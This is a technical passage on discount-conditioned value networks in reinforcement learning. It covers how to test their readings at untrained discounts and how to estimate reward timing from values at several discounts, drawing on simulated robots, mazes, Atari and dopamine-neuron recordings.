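Tang and colleagues tested the sampling on a random environment with ten states, using values at γ = 0.2 to estimate values at γ = 0.8. With exact calculations, the error fell exponentially as they added terms. With estimates from ten sampled trajectories, it fell at first and then rose slightly, because each extra term adds noise. When the starting values were noisier, fewer terms gave the best result.

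There is also an exact version without a cut-off in the number of terms:

V(s, γ′) = V(s, γ) + (γ′−γ) × (sum over t ≥ 1 of γ′ᵗ⁻¹ × the expected V(state after t steps, γ))

A user with long recordings of the policy can evaluate the network at a trained discount in every recorded state and apply this formula, averaging over recordings if the environment or policy is random. If each of those values is off by at most e, the result is off by at most e × (1−γ)/(1−γ′). For γ = 0.99, that is 2e at γ′ = 0.995 and 10e at γ′ = 0.999. Using a limited number of recordings adds noise beyond this bound.

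The paper's larger experiments use simulated robots and PPO, a widely used policy-learning algorithm. Raising PPO's discount from 0.99 to 0.999 generally hurt its performance. Mixing in the one-term expansion with a weight of 0.01 generally improved its performance over five random seeds. Because the weight is so small, we can infer little from the improvement about how accurate the expanded values are.

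### Capping the longest horizons

Chung and colleagues' universal horizon model takes the number of steps ahead, n, as an input. They designed it partly to avoid a weakness of models that sample a future state at a random delay, with the discount setting the distribution of delays. At high discounts, some of those delays are very long, and it is hard to learn to predict states that far ahead accurately.

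The method draws n from a geometric distribution and replaces any draw above a cap with the cap. If n is below the cap, the value target combines a predicted reward with the value estimate at the predicted state. If n equals the cap, the target is only the value estimate at the predicted state. Repeated updates of this kind provably converge to the correct value, so the cap by itself introduces no error when the model's predictions are exact.

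The cap is much shorter than the discount would suggest. The value network uses γ = 0.999, but the typical settings draw n with an average of about 5 steps on the standard tasks and 10 on the long ones. Chung and colleagues set the cap using a quantile of 0.2. If 0.2 is the probability of drawing a larger n, which fits their results, the cap is about 8 steps on the standard tasks and 16 on the long ones. They also lengthen the horizon gradually during training, because predictions for large n are inaccurate early on.

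| Tasks | Random-delay model | Capped model | Values from recorded trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 standard tasks | 48% | 55% | 52% |
| 25 tasks with poor data | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| 25 long tasks | 16% | 22% | 13% |

These success rates are averages, and the largest maze is a clear exception to the pattern. There, learning from recorded trajectories succeeded 46 per cent of the time and the capped model only 10 per cent. In a separate comparison on some of the long tasks, a cap at a quantile of 0.1 or 0.2 worked better than almost no cap, although the best setting varied by task.

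The cap does not make predictions beyond it accurate. The value network accounts for everything further away, and it learns by bootstrapping at γ = 0.999. The method therefore supports learning long-horizon values directly at the discount of interest, but not querying a value network above its trained range. Chung and colleagues note that scarce data can still force the model to extrapolate and that longer horizons may need larger networks.

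### Training at a low discount and judging at a higher one

People sometimes use a low-discount value in place of a high-discount one. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied when this helps. They generated 1,000 random 16-state grid worlds, estimated the values of a policy that acts at random, and compared the estimates with the true values at γ = 0.99. When data were scarce, training at a lower discount gave a smaller error than training at 0.99.

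They explain this with an exact equivalence. TD learning at a discount γ produces the same weights as TD learning at a higher discount γₑ with a penalty on large values, λV², where

λ = (γₑ−γ)/(2γ)

The equivalence also requires multiplying the rewards by γₑ/γ and the step size by γ/γₑ. For training at γ = 0.9 and evaluation at γₑ = 0.99, the penalty weight λ is 0.05. The penalty keeps the estimates from fitting noise in a small data set. In the grid worlds, it helped most when the data covered the states evenly and when the process moved slowly between parts of the environment.

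In simulated robot tasks with 200,000 steps of experience, agents trained at a discount factor around 0.99 earned the most undiscounted reward. With less experience, lower discount factors generally did better.

A value at a low discount factor is a biased estimate of the value at a higher one. For a steady reward of 1, the value is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The lower discount gives a more accurate estimate only when errors from limited data are larger than this bias. However, Amit and colleagues found similar results when they scored how well the estimates ranked the states. A user who only needs to know which of two states is better may therefore be able to use a trained discount, particularly if the network learned from little data.

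### Below the trained range

Discounts below the trained range are easier to handle than those above it, because at γ = 0 the value is the expected next reward. If training included γ = 0, as it did for the Γ-nets, no discounts lie below the trained range. Otherwise, one can learn the expected next reward directly from the recorded rewards, without bootstrapping, and use that estimate as the value at γ = 0. Any discount between 0 and the lowest trained one then lies between two discounts with estimated values, so the interpolation bounds apply.

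When the discount factor γ is very low, the expected next reward is a reasonable estimate of the value. If expected rewards lie between −R and R, the two differ by at most Rγ/(1−γ), which is about 0.11R at γ = 0.1.

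## Testing a reading with and without known returns

The strongest check on a value at an untrained discount is to run the policy many times from the same state and average the discounted rewards it collects. This is Monte Carlo evaluation. It requires an environment that the tester can reset to a chosen state. Without resets, the tester can only check whether the reading fits recorded transitions, the network's other readings or the readings of other networks, and a wrong value can pass all of these checks. A sensible order is:

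1. Settle which policy the value describes, and undo any scaling by 1−γ.
2. If the environment allows resets, compare the reading with Monte Carlo returns, at the discount in question and at the trained discounts around it.
3. If only recordings of the policy exist, compare readings with the discounted rewards that followed in them, wherever the recordings run on for long enough.
4. Compute the TD error at the untrained discount and divide it by 1−γ.
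5. If expected rewards are never negative, check the shape of the value curve.
6. Check the identity that links the values at two discounts.
7. Compare the reading with other training seeds and with a fixed-discount head trained for the purpose.
8. In tasks with a goal, check that values rise along a good path towards it.

### Monte Carlo returns

The Γ-net experiments are a good model for step 2. For *Centipede*, Sherstan and colleagues let the trained agent play several episodes. In each one, they saved the state of the game and the agent every 30 steps, starting at a random step between 10 and 99. Together with the start of the episode, this gave 269 saved states. From each, they played 1,000 episodes to the end, averaged the discounted rewards, and compared the averages with the network's values at the nine test horizons.

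A tester who saves the undiscounted rewards can apply any γ afterwards, so the same episodes can test a discount inside a gap or above the trained range. Where episodes are very long or never end, the tester has to cut them off. If no reward is larger than R, stopping after T steps leaves out at most a share γᵀ of the largest possible value, R/(1−γ):

| γ | Steps that leave out at most 1% | Steps that leave out at most 0.1% |
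|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

A run of 4.6 effective horizons is therefore enough to keep the truncation error within 1 per cent of the largest possible value, which may be far more than the value of the state in question. At γ = 0.99, for example, a run of 459 steps misses a single reward of 1 at delay 500, which is worth 0.0066.

Averaging over more runs also gives a more accurate estimate of the value. Suppose the reward in the delay-20 example arrives only half the time. At γ = 0.99, the value is 0.41, and the average of 10 runs is typically off by 0.13. With 1,000 runs, the typical error falls to 0.013, or 3 per cent of the value. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, one run is enough. In the Atari tests, most of the randomness came from a setting that makes the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time.

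A network that matches the returns is accurate for the kinds of state in the test set, which in this case all came from the agent's own play. The match is little evidence that the network is accurate for states the agent rarely reaches.

With recordings alone, each state has only one return, which is too noisy to judge a single reading. Averaging the difference between readings and returns over many states shows whether the readings tend to be too high or too low. Errors of opposite sign cancel in that average, so it helps to repeat the comparison within groups of similar states.

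### Networks that always predict the average

While comparing settings, Sherstan and colleagues found that a network could have the lowest squared error even though it had learned to return the same number for every state, the average of the expected returns.

Suppose three states have true values of 9, 10 and 11. A network that always predicts 10 has a mean squared error of 0.67. A network that predicts 10, 11 and 12 has a larger error of 1, although it ranks the states correctly and gets every difference between their values right.

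To catch such networks, Sherstan and colleagues first computed the correlation between predicted and average returns across the saved states, then compared squared errors only among settings where it was positive. Even a correlation of 0.05 would pass this test, so the size of the correlation is worth reporting as well.

Correlation has the opposite weakness, because it ignores errors of scale and offset. A network that returns 90, 100 and 110 for the three states has a perfect correlation but is wrong by a factor of ten. A test needs both measures, with the correlation computed separately at each discount. Values usually grow with the horizon, so a network that ignores the state can still have a high correlation when the discounts are pooled.

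### The TD error at the untrained discount

Without known returns, the tester can still use recorded transitions, querying the network at the untrained discount for both states of a transition and computing the TD error from the recorded reward. In a random environment, even a perfect network has nonzero TD errors. If the last step of an episode gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, the correct value before it is 0.5 and every TD error there is 0.5 or −0.5. The average TD error for each state, called the Bellman error, is therefore more useful than the individual errors.

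A small Bellman error does not guarantee a small value error. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that if the Bellman error averages C in size over the states the policy visits, with later visits discounted, the average value error lies between C/(1+γ) and C/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 allows an average value error from about 0.5 to 100.

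If a network's values at γ = 0.99 are too high by 5 in every state of a task that never ends, most of the error cancels between successive states, and the TD error is 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05. Dividing its size by 1−γ gives the true value error of 5. If the errors instead alternated between +5 and −5 from one state to the next, the TD errors would be 9.95 in size, 199 times larger for the same size of value error. Networks tend to represent successive states similarly, so errors that cancel are probably more common.

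Fujimoto and colleagues checked this on simulated robots, using the average return of an expert policy as the truth. One training method, Bellman residual minimization, reduces the TD error directly by adjusting the estimates for both states. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, moves only the current state's estimate towards a fixed target, as Γ-net training does. Some of the training data came from the expert and some from noisier versions of it. The results for a simulated humanoid, with value errors as a share of the average true value, were:

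| Noise in the policy that collected the data | Squared Bellman error, residual minimization | Value error, residual minimization | Squared Bellman error, fitted Q-evaluation | Value error, fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 6% | 45.58 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 69% | 137.83 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 63% | 483.69 | 10% |

At the highest noise level, the network with the far smaller Bellman error was six times less accurate. Part of the reason is missing data. Suppose a recording contains only the step from one state to a second, and the true value of both is 0. A network that returns 10 for the first and 10.10 for the second has a TD error of almost zero at γ = 0.99, because the recording has no step out of the second state to check its value against. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that whenever the data lack a transition that the policy would make, some wrong value function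 has zero Bellman error on the data.

The TD error is more informative when the data come from the policy itself. In experiments on such data, Bellman error correlated strongly with value error among networks trained by the same method, so a tester could reasonably use TD error to compare two versions of a Γ-net. To compare discounts, the tester would first need to divide the TD error by 1−γ, since an average TD error of 0.01 allows an average value error of up to 0.1 at γ = 0.9, 1 at 0.99 and 10 at 0.999.

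The bound is unnecessary when the recording is unbroken, because the sum of the TD errors, each multiplied by γ to the power of its delay, is exactly the recorded return minus the reading. This is the comparison in step 3.

### The shape of the value curve

If expected rewards are never negative, the power series in γ implies that the unscaled value curve never falls, is convex on both ordinary and log-log axes, and equals the expected next reward at γ = 0. One way to test this is to query one state at about ten discounts whose horizons grow by a constant factor, and compute the slope between each pair of neighbouring points. No slope should be negative or smaller than the one before it.

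Suppose a network returns these values in the delay-20 example:

| γ | Network's value | Slope from the previous row | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.122 | | 0.122 |
| 0.95 | 0.358 | 4.7 | 0.358 |
| 0.97 | 0.400 | 2.1 | 0.544 |
| 0.99 | 0.818 | 20.9 | 0.818 |

The values rise throughout, but the slope drops from 4.7 to 2.1, so at least one value is wrong, though the test does not show which. Someone who knows that the network was trained at discount factors of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 would suspect the value at 0.97.

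Small errors in the values can cause large errors in the slope between nearby discount factors. If each value can be off by 0.05, the slope between γ = 0.98 and 0.99 can be off by 10, so a dip of less than 10 in that slope is not evidence of a new problem.

A curve can have the right shape and still give the wrong values. Suppose the network returns γ¹⁰ instead of γ²⁰ in the delay-20 example. Like the true curve, its curve starts at 0, rises, is convex and is a straight line on log-log axes, but its value at γ = 0.9 is 0.35 instead of 0.12. A network that returns the same plausible curve for every state would also pass a check of shape in every state.

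Only the check at γ = 0 compares the curve with actual rewards. The tester can average the recorded next rewards from similar states and compare that average with the network's value. If the network doubled every value, this comparison would reveal it in states where the next reward is not zero. In the delay-20 example, the only such state is the last one in the corridor.

### The identity between two discounts

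The identity behind the Taylor expansion of Tang and colleagues can also test a reading that the network already gives:

V(s, γ′) = V(s, γ) + (γ′−γ) × (sum over t of γᵗ × the expected V at γ′ of the state reached after t+1 steps)

The tester records a run of the policy from the state of interest and queries the network at γ′ in every later state. The tester then computes the right-hand side and subtracts it from the network's direct value at γ′. If the environment or policy is random, the right-hand side must be averaged over several recordings. The recordings can be short because the weights γᵗ use the lower discount. To test a reading at γ′ = 0.99 against one at γ = 0.9, 44 steps keep the cut-off error below 1 per cent of the largest possible value, whereas a Monte Carlo run needs 459.

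When γ = 0, only the next state counts and the gap is the TD error at γ′, apart from its sign and with the network's own value at γ = 0 in place of the reward. A higher γ makes the test more sensitive to some errors. The table shows this for a policy that earns 1 at every step, with true values of 10 and 100:

| Fault in the network | Reading at 0.9 | Reading at 0.99 | TD error at 0.99 | Gap in the identity |
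|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 too high at 0.99 only | 10 | 105 | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| 5 too high at both discounts | 15 | 105 | −0.05 | −4.5 |
| Values as if each reward were 1.05 | 10.5 | 105 | −0.05 | 0 |

The TD error is equally small for all three faults. The identity gives a gap 10 times larger for the first fault and 90 times larger for the second, but it misses the third because it does not include rewards. Readings for the wrong rewards satisfy the identity as long as they are consistent with each other, and so does a network that returns 0 for everything. The identity therefore has to be combined with a test that uses rewards, such as the TD error or the check at γ = 0.

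A gap can also mean that the network holds best-policy values. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 at delay 2 and a reward of 3 at delay 10, the best-policy values are 0.64 at γ = 0.8 and 1.80 at γ′ = 0.95. Along the path of an agent that takes the late reward, the right-hand side is 2.11 instead of 1.80, even though both readings are correct.

Passing this consistency check is weaker evidence of accuracy if training rewarded consistency. The horizon-consistency loss of Farebrother and colleagues trains a state predictor on a closely related identity, so a model trained this way should nearly satisfy this one whether or not its predictions are accurate.

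A test on another kind of model shows that consistency can improve with little change in accuracy. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) describes a model that predicts future states both directly and by chaining shorter predictions, with an extra training term that makes the two agree. The term improved agreement, but at 16 steps ahead the error score of the direct predictions moved only from 0.5451 to 0.5444, and that of the chained ones from 0.5443 to 0.5453. A perfect predictor would have scored 0.5419, so there was little room to improve. *MDN-VJEPA* also notes that agreement means nothing if both predictions become inaccurate together.

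### Other seeds and a fresh head

Retraining a network with a different random seed changes its initial weights and usually the order of its data. If two seeds give values of 1.0 and 1.6 for the same state and discount, at least one is off by 0.3 or more. Six seeds, the number Sherstan and colleagues used on Atari, is a reasonable minimum for checking a single reading.

Agreement between networks trained from different seeds rules out only errors that vary from run to run. The networks share the same data, design and way of taking γ as input, so they also share any error that comes from these. For example, networks that all continue in a straight line in τ above the trained range can agree on the same wrong value. Comparing seeds is more informative inside a gap between trained discounts, where the random starting weights can affect how the curve bends.

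A fixed-discount head trained at the discount in question is a more independent check, because it doesn't have to generalise over discounts. It should use the same recordings and policy as the conditioned network. When the two disagree, the fixed-discount head is usually the better guess, because separate networks did well against the Γ-net on Atari.

The new head can still share errors with the old network. If it reads the same recorded layer of the agent's network, it lacks whatever information that layer leaves out. If it learns by bootstrapping, it may fail at long horizons in the same way. Where the recordings are long enough, training the head directly on the discounted returns avoids bootstrapping, but the targets are noisier.

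### The order test along a path to the goal

In some tasks the agent only has to reach a goal, and it receives a reward of −1 for each step before the goal. The value of the best policy then rises with every step along an optimal path. *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test value networks trained only on recorded data. It compares each state on an optimal path with the state k steps later. The order consistency ratio is roughly the share of pairs in which the network gives the later state the higher value. A network that ordered the states at random would score about 0.5.

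The test used simulated ants and humanoids in mazes, on optimal paths of 250 to 2,000 steps, with k = 25 for the ant and 100 for the humanoid. The values came from an existing method, HIQL, which uses them to choose intermediate goals. Close to the goal, these values matched the optimal ones well. Further away, they were often in the wrong order.

Distant states are hard to order by value. At γ = 0.995, the discount Ahn and colleagues list for the humanoid, the optimal value is −126.6 at 200 steps from the goal and −78.8 at 100 steps, a difference of about 48. At 2,000 and 1,900 steps, the values are both about −200 and differ by 0.006, so a tiny error can reverse their order.

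A higher discount should help, because it spreads the distant values apart. Ahn and colleagues tried replacing γ with γ to the power 1/n, where n was 15 for the ant and 20 for the humanoid. For the humanoid, this raises the effective horizon from 200 to about 4,000 steps, and the difference between the two distant states grows from 0.006 to about 61. The ratio hardly moved:

| Task | Ratio at the usual γ | Ratio at the higher γ | Ratio with the new method | Success at the usual γ | Success with the new method |
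|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze, noisy data | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 4% | 75% |
| Ant, giant maze, short recordings | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 2% | 37% |
| Humanoid, large maze, short recordings | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 12% | 57% |
| Humanoid, giant maze, short recordings | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 28% | 79% |

Small differences between the true values therefore can't fully explain the failure. The learned values must also have been less accurate, relative to those differences, at the higher discount. Because these networks failed at discounts they were trained on, the result suggests that readings of a discount-conditioned network may be unreliable at long horizons in general, not only at untrained ones.

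The new method treats n recorded steps as one step with one reward and one discount, so when n = 20, a path of 2,000 steps becomes a path of 100. It restored most of the order, but the ratio fell again when n was too large. Ahn and colleagues say some pairs of states and goals remain in the wrong order.

*Occupancy Reward Shaping* (2026) finds related failures with a step-by-step version of the order test, which measures the share of steps along an expert's path at which the learned value falls. In *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Kang, Kim and Oh (2026) found that an ordinary network gave high values to states that were close to the goal in a straight line but separated from it by a wall. The order test can reveal this error if the optimal path passes through such a state before turning away from the goal, but it doesn't check states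 off the path.

The test also does not measure the size of the values, since doubling them all, or applying any other transformation that keeps their order, leaves the ratio unchanged. A high ratio does not guarantee that the values are useful. For the ant in the giant maze, the ratio was 0.91 but the success rate was 2 per cent.

The tester can apply the test to a fixed policy that is not optimal by using the policy's own paths, provided that the environment and the policy are deterministic and the only reward comes at the end. Each value should then be 1/γ times the value one step earlier, so the tester can check the size of each increase as well as its direction. If the policy collects rewards along the way, correct values can fall after each one.

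## Estimating when reward is expected from values at several discounts

The simplest way to estimate when reward is expected uses values at only two discount factors, but it can magnify errors in those values. Lowering the discount factor reduces the value of distant rewards more than that of near ones, so the ratio between the two values depends on the delay.

### The log-slope readout

Suppose a policy collects a single reward R at delay t. Its value is Rγᵗ, and the logarithm of the value is log R + t log γ. Subtracting the logarithms at two discounts γ₁ and γ₂ removes R and leaves

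delay = log(V(γ₂)/V(γ₁)) / log(γ₂/γ₁)

In the delay-20 example, the values at discounts of 0.9 and 0.95 are 0.122 and 0.358. The logarithm of the ratio of the values is 1.081, and the logarithm of the ratio of the discounts is 0.0541. Dividing the first logarithm by the second gives a delay of 20.

With several rewards, the formula gives the slope of a line between two points on the log-log plot, which is the weighted mean delay averaged over the interval between the discounts. If no expected reward is negative, that mean can't fall as γ rises, so a higher pair of discounts never gives a lower reading. The table shows readings from exact values:

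| Rewards | Read at 0.8 and 0.9 | Read at 0.9 and 0.95 | Read at 0.95 and 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at delay 20 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 at delays 5 and 20 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 10.4 |
| 1 at every step | 5.9 | 12.8 | 26.7 |
| +1 at delay 5, −1 at delay 20 | 3.3 | −2.2 | −15.4 |

Only the first row gives the time of an actual reward. With rewards at delays 5 and 20, the reading is a mean that matches neither. For a steady stream, the reading mostly reflects the discounts chosen, and the slope at a single discount is exactly τ−1. The middle reading alone might suggest that reward is about 13 steps away, although it comes at every step. In the last row, the penalty first makes the reward look closer than it is, then produces negative delays.

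Uncertain timing and divided rewards can also produce the same value curve. A reward of 1 that comes at delay 5 or delay 20 with equal probability has the same curve as two certain rewards of 0.5 at those delays. To check a reading at one discount against recorded runs, a tester should add up t × γᵗ × reward over all the runs and divide by the total of γᵗ × reward. Computing a mean delay for each run and then averaging those means gives a different answer. For the uncertain reward at γ = 0.9, it gives 12.5 instead of the correct slope of 7.6.

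An error that multiplies a state's values at every discount by the same factor doesn't change the estimated timing. Masset and colleagues use this to show that timing can be estimated before the values have converged. Their proof covers agents that keep a table of estimates and receive positive rewards that always arrive at the same steps. In that setting, a reward at delay t contributes γᵗ times a factor that doesn't depend on γ throughout TD learning. In the 21-state corridor with a learning rate of 0.5, for example, the estimated value at the start is about 56 per cent of the true value after 42 runs. The percentage is the same at every discount, so the estimated delay is already exactly 20 steps.

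With several rewards, the agent learns the early ones first, so the estimated time to reward is too short until learning finishes. With a neural network, the errors at different discounts aren't necessarily in proportion.

### How interpolation produces a false time

Suppose the true delay to a reward is 20 steps, and a network is exact at γ = 0.90 and 0.95 but interpolates linearly in γ between them. At 0.925 it returns 0.240 instead of 0.210. The estimated delay is then 24.8 steps from the values at 0.90 and 0.925, and 15.0 steps from those at 0.925 and 0.95. With non-negative rewards, the estimate can't fall as γ rises, so comparing the two shows that at least one value is wrong. Either estimate alone would look plausible, despite being off by about five steps.

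Differentiating the network to get the slope at a single discount makes the problem worse. The estimate, γ × (dV/dγ) / V, is 35.1 just above γ = 0.90 and 12.6 just below γ = 0.95. If the network takes both γ and τ as inputs, the derivative must also include the effect of γ through τ, where dτ/dγ = τ². Code that differentiates only with respect to the γ input omits this term.

Other artifacts give no sign of error. If the network's output is a straight line in τ between the same two discounts, the readings are 18.3 and 21.8. They rise with γ, as they would for several non-negative rewards. Because the rate of the rise equals the variance of the delay, a user could infer a standard deviation of about 11 steps and conclude that the rewards are spread over a wide period when there is only one reward.

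Reading the two trained discounts directly gives exactly 20 in both cases. Querying a discount between them makes the estimate depend on the network's interpolation without adding information about rewards. So when the training code lists specific discounts, an estimate of reward timing should use those. If the network was trained on a continuous range, the user can choose the spacing between discounts.

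Above the trained range, the errors can be much larger. In the delay-20 example, extending a straight line in τ through the exact values at 0.98 and 0.99 gives a value of 3.52 at γ = 0.999, which makes the reading between 0.99 and 0.999 161 steps. A straight line in γ gives 16.9 steps, much closer to the true 20. But only the line in γ fails the shape test, because 16.9 is lower than the reading of 20 between 0.98 and 0.99.

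In a deterministic task with a single reward, the user can also check that the estimated number of steps to the reward falls by one at each step. With the straight line in γ, the estimate from the lower half of the gap falls from 24.8 to 17.7 over the first five steps of the corridor, which is 7.1 instead of 5. This check doesn't detect a constant error. If the estimate were ten steps too long in every state, it would still fall by one at each step, and the error would show only when the reward arrived early.

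### Errors in the values and the spacing of the discounts

How far errors in the values shift the reading depends on the spacing of the discounts. If the lower value is too small by a share e and the upper one too large by the same share, the reading shifts by about

2e / log(γ₂/γ₁)

In the delay-20 example, if one value is 2 per cent too high and the other 2 per cent too low, the estimated delay shifts by 3.8 steps at discounts of 0.95 and 0.96, but by only 0.7 steps at 0.90 and 0.95. When the upper horizon is twice the lower one, opposite errors of a fraction e shift the estimate by roughly 2e times the upper horizon. At horizons of 100 and 200 steps, 2 per cent errors therefore shift it by about 8 steps.

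Network errors aren't always proportional to the value. Suppose instead that the lower value is 0.01 too small and the upper one 0.01 too large, whatever the discounts. For a reward of 1 at delay 20, the readings are:

| Discounts | Horizons (steps) | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 5 and 10 | 37.8 |
| 0.9 and 0.95 | 10 and 20 | 22.1 |
| 0.95 and 0.975 | 20 and 40 | 21.7 |
| 0.975 and 0.9875 | 40 and 80 | 22.3 |
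| 0.9875 and 0.99375 | 80 and 160 | 23.8 |

Estimates of the delay are most accurate when they come from horizons close to it. At much shorter horizons, the value is so small that the error is large by comparison. At much longer ones, the two values are nearly equal, so their difference is hard to measure. The user doesn't know the delay in advance, but can make estimates from several pairs of horizons and give more weight to those whose horizons are near the delay they estimate.

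If the network instead adds a constant 0.05 to both values in the example, the delay estimated from discounts 0.9 and 0.95 drops from 20 to 16.0, because an offset that doesn't depend on γ looks like an extra reward at delay 0. A good way to look for such an offset is to evaluate a state from which no reward follows, where the value should be zero at every discount.

Spacing the discounts widely reduces the effect of noise but loses detail about timing when there are several rewards. With rewards of 1 at delays 5 and 20, the estimated mean delay is 8.6 steps from the values at γ = 0.9 and 0.95, and 10.4 steps from those at 0.95 and 0.975. This increase implies a standard deviation of 6.8 steps, close to the correct 7.0 at γ = 0.95. Using only the values at γ = 0.5 and 0.99 gives an estimated mean delay of 5.9 steps. Opposite 2 per cent errors in the two values would shift this estimate by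 less than 0.1, but it averages over mean delays that range from 5.0 to 11.9 and does not reveal the second reward.

Doubling the horizon from one discount to the next also works well for readouts. It gives several readings, each with moderate noise, and the change between them shows whether the rewards are spread out.

### Why a full schedule is harder to recover

Recovering the expected reward at every delay means solving a system of linear equations. Each discount γ gives one equation, V(γ) = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, where cₖ is the unknown expected reward at delay k. Small errors in the values can hide large differences between reward schedules, even when the rewards come soon.

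A single reward of 1 at delay 20 is hard to distinguish from two rewards of 0.5 at delays 18 and 22. Their values differ by only 0.5 per cent at γ = 0.95 and by 2.2 per cent at γ = 0.9, where both values are smaller. Across all discounts, the absolute difference is largest near γ = 0.905, where it is about 0.0027. Telling the two schedules apart reliably from a network's values there would require errors below about 0.0014.

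Querying a discount-conditioned network at a thousand discounts produces a thousand equations, but the network's errors at neighbouring discounts are usually similar, so they don't average out.

Methods that recover a schedule therefore use regularisation, which adds a preference for some schedules over others. A common choice, and the one Masset and colleagues use, is to minimise

(mismatch with the values)² + α² × (sum of the squared rewards)

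Any schedule is a sum of patterns, each with a strength σ that measures how much it affects the values. The method multiplies its estimate of each pattern by σ²/(σ²+α²). Masset and colleagues set α to 2, so a pattern of strength 20 keeps 99 per cent of its size, one of strength 2 keeps half, and one of strength 0.2 keeps 1 per cent. Fine details of timing have low strengths and mostly disappear, so the estimated schedule is smooth even if the real one is not.

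The delay-20 example shows how much this preference fills in. Take the exact values at 0.9 and 0.95 and look for the schedule with the smallest sum of squares that reproduces both. It is

cₜ = 0.163 × 0.95ᵗ − 0.191 × 0.9ᵗ

The regularised estimate is a low hump that peaks at 0.037 at delay 16 and stays above half that height from delay 6 to delay 39. It is slightly negative at the first three delays, although the true schedule has no penalties. The log-slope readout gives a delay of exactly 20 from the same two values because it assumes a single reward, which is correct here. Neither that assumption nor the regularisation comes from the values, so a wide hump may reflect the regularisation as easily as real uncertainty about the timing.

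### Readouts in simulations and in the brain

Three projects offer ways to estimate the timing of future events from quantities that decay at many rates. None of them tests predictions at a discount not used in training, so they are evidence about estimating time in general, not about how accurate a network is between or beyond its trained discounts.

*Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* (Tiganj, Gershman and colleagues, 2018) uses a record of the recent past instead of trained values. The record is held in units that respond to a stimulus and then decay, each at its own rate, which plays the same role as −log γ. A second layer approximately inverts this transform of the past, so that each of its units peaks at a particular time after the stimulus. When a reward arrives, the model links it to the units active at that moment. The next time the stimulus appears, these links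 produce a timeline of what is likely to follow.

The timeline is less precise for later events. The formula for a unit's response gives a spread in time of √(k+1)/k times the peak time, where k is a whole number that sets the precision of the inverse. With k = 16, the spread is about 26 per cent of the peak time, or 5 steps for a delay of 20. A larger k makes the timeline more precise but also more sensitive to noise, because the method has to compute a k-th derivative across the decay rates. Masset and colleagues rejected this inverse for their own data because it is not robust when there are too few neurons to cover the range of discounts.

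Tiganj and colleagues illustrate the method in simulations but don't measure errors in the predicted times. When they make every interval in a task four times longer, the predicted timeline stretches by the same factor. In another simulation, a punishment comes after 10 time units and a larger reward after 20, and the timeline shows them as separate events. The log-slope readout can't do this, because a penalty can make its result meaningless.

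#### A simulated agent with three discounts

Masset and colleagues trained a small neural network, the decoder, to predict the step of a reward from a simulated agent's value estimates. The agent moved along a track of 15 states with one reward, whose size varied from 1 to 10 and whose time varied from step 1 to step 15. A table-based learner estimated the value of the first state at γ = 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. The decoder received these three values and learned over 2,000 episodes from feedback only on whether its answer was right.

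Three discounts gave better results than one, because a single value can't separate a small early reward from a large late one, and adding a second or third discount makes this possible. When Masset and colleagues mixed 10 per cent of the average value across all three discounts into each learner's targets, the decoder identified the correct step 82 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing. With two rewards on the track, five discounts gave more accurate answers than three.

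The decoder was trained on the same three discounts and the same kind of task it was tested on, so it could learn to correct systematic distortions in the values, which a fixed formula such as the log-slope readout can't do. It always output one of the 15 steps, and would do so even for a steady stream of reward. Masset and colleagues chose a trained decoder partly because the linear inverse is very sensitive to noise and performed poorly on these tasks.

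#### Decoding reward times from dopamine neurons

The same paper applies the linear inverse to recordings of dopamine neurons in mice. The firing of these brain cells resembles a TD error. Each of four odours signalled a different delay before water arrived (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). No reward arrives at the moment of the odour, and the mouse's expectation just before it is the same in every trial. The TD error at that moment therefore depends on the discounted value of the coming water, so the neuron's response can stand in for that value.

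For each of 50 neurons from eight mice, Masset and colleagues fitted a baseline, a gain and a discount factor to the responses in half of the trials. They subtracted the baseline, which removes constant offsets that would make the delay look shorter. They then used the responses in the other half to estimate a distribution of reward times, in steps of 0.1 seconds up to 12 seconds. This gives about 120 unknowns for 50 measurements, so much of the estimate comes from regularisation. Finally, they set negative probabilities to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1, which gives a valid distribution but hides negative values that could indicate an error.

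For all four odours, the decoded distributions were closer to the true delays than those from a control with shuffled neurons. At delays of 1.5, 3.75 and 9.375 seconds, but not at 0.6 seconds, they were also closer than those from a model with a single average discount. The very small p-values come from 200 resamplings of the same recordings. They show that the ranking of the decoders is stable, but not how many seconds a typical estimate is off by.

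The estimate for the longest delay, 9.375 seconds, depends on a minority of the neurons. The average fitted discount was 0.56 per second, and a neuron with that discount responds to a reward 9.375 seconds away with only 0.4 per cent of its response to an immediate one. For a neuron with a discount of 0.77, one standard deviation above the average, the figure is 9 per cent. A value network has the same limitation if few of the discounts it was trained on have long horizons.

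The held-out trials used the same four delays as the trials used to estimate the discounts, so the test doesn't show how the decoder would handle a new delay. In a more demanding test, Masset and colleagues estimated the neurons' discounts from a separate task, in which the mouse approached a reward along a virtual track, and used those discounts to decode the odour responses. The decoder beat the shuffled control at the three longer delays, but not at 0.6 seconds. For the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the correlation between the two sets of discounts was 0.45.

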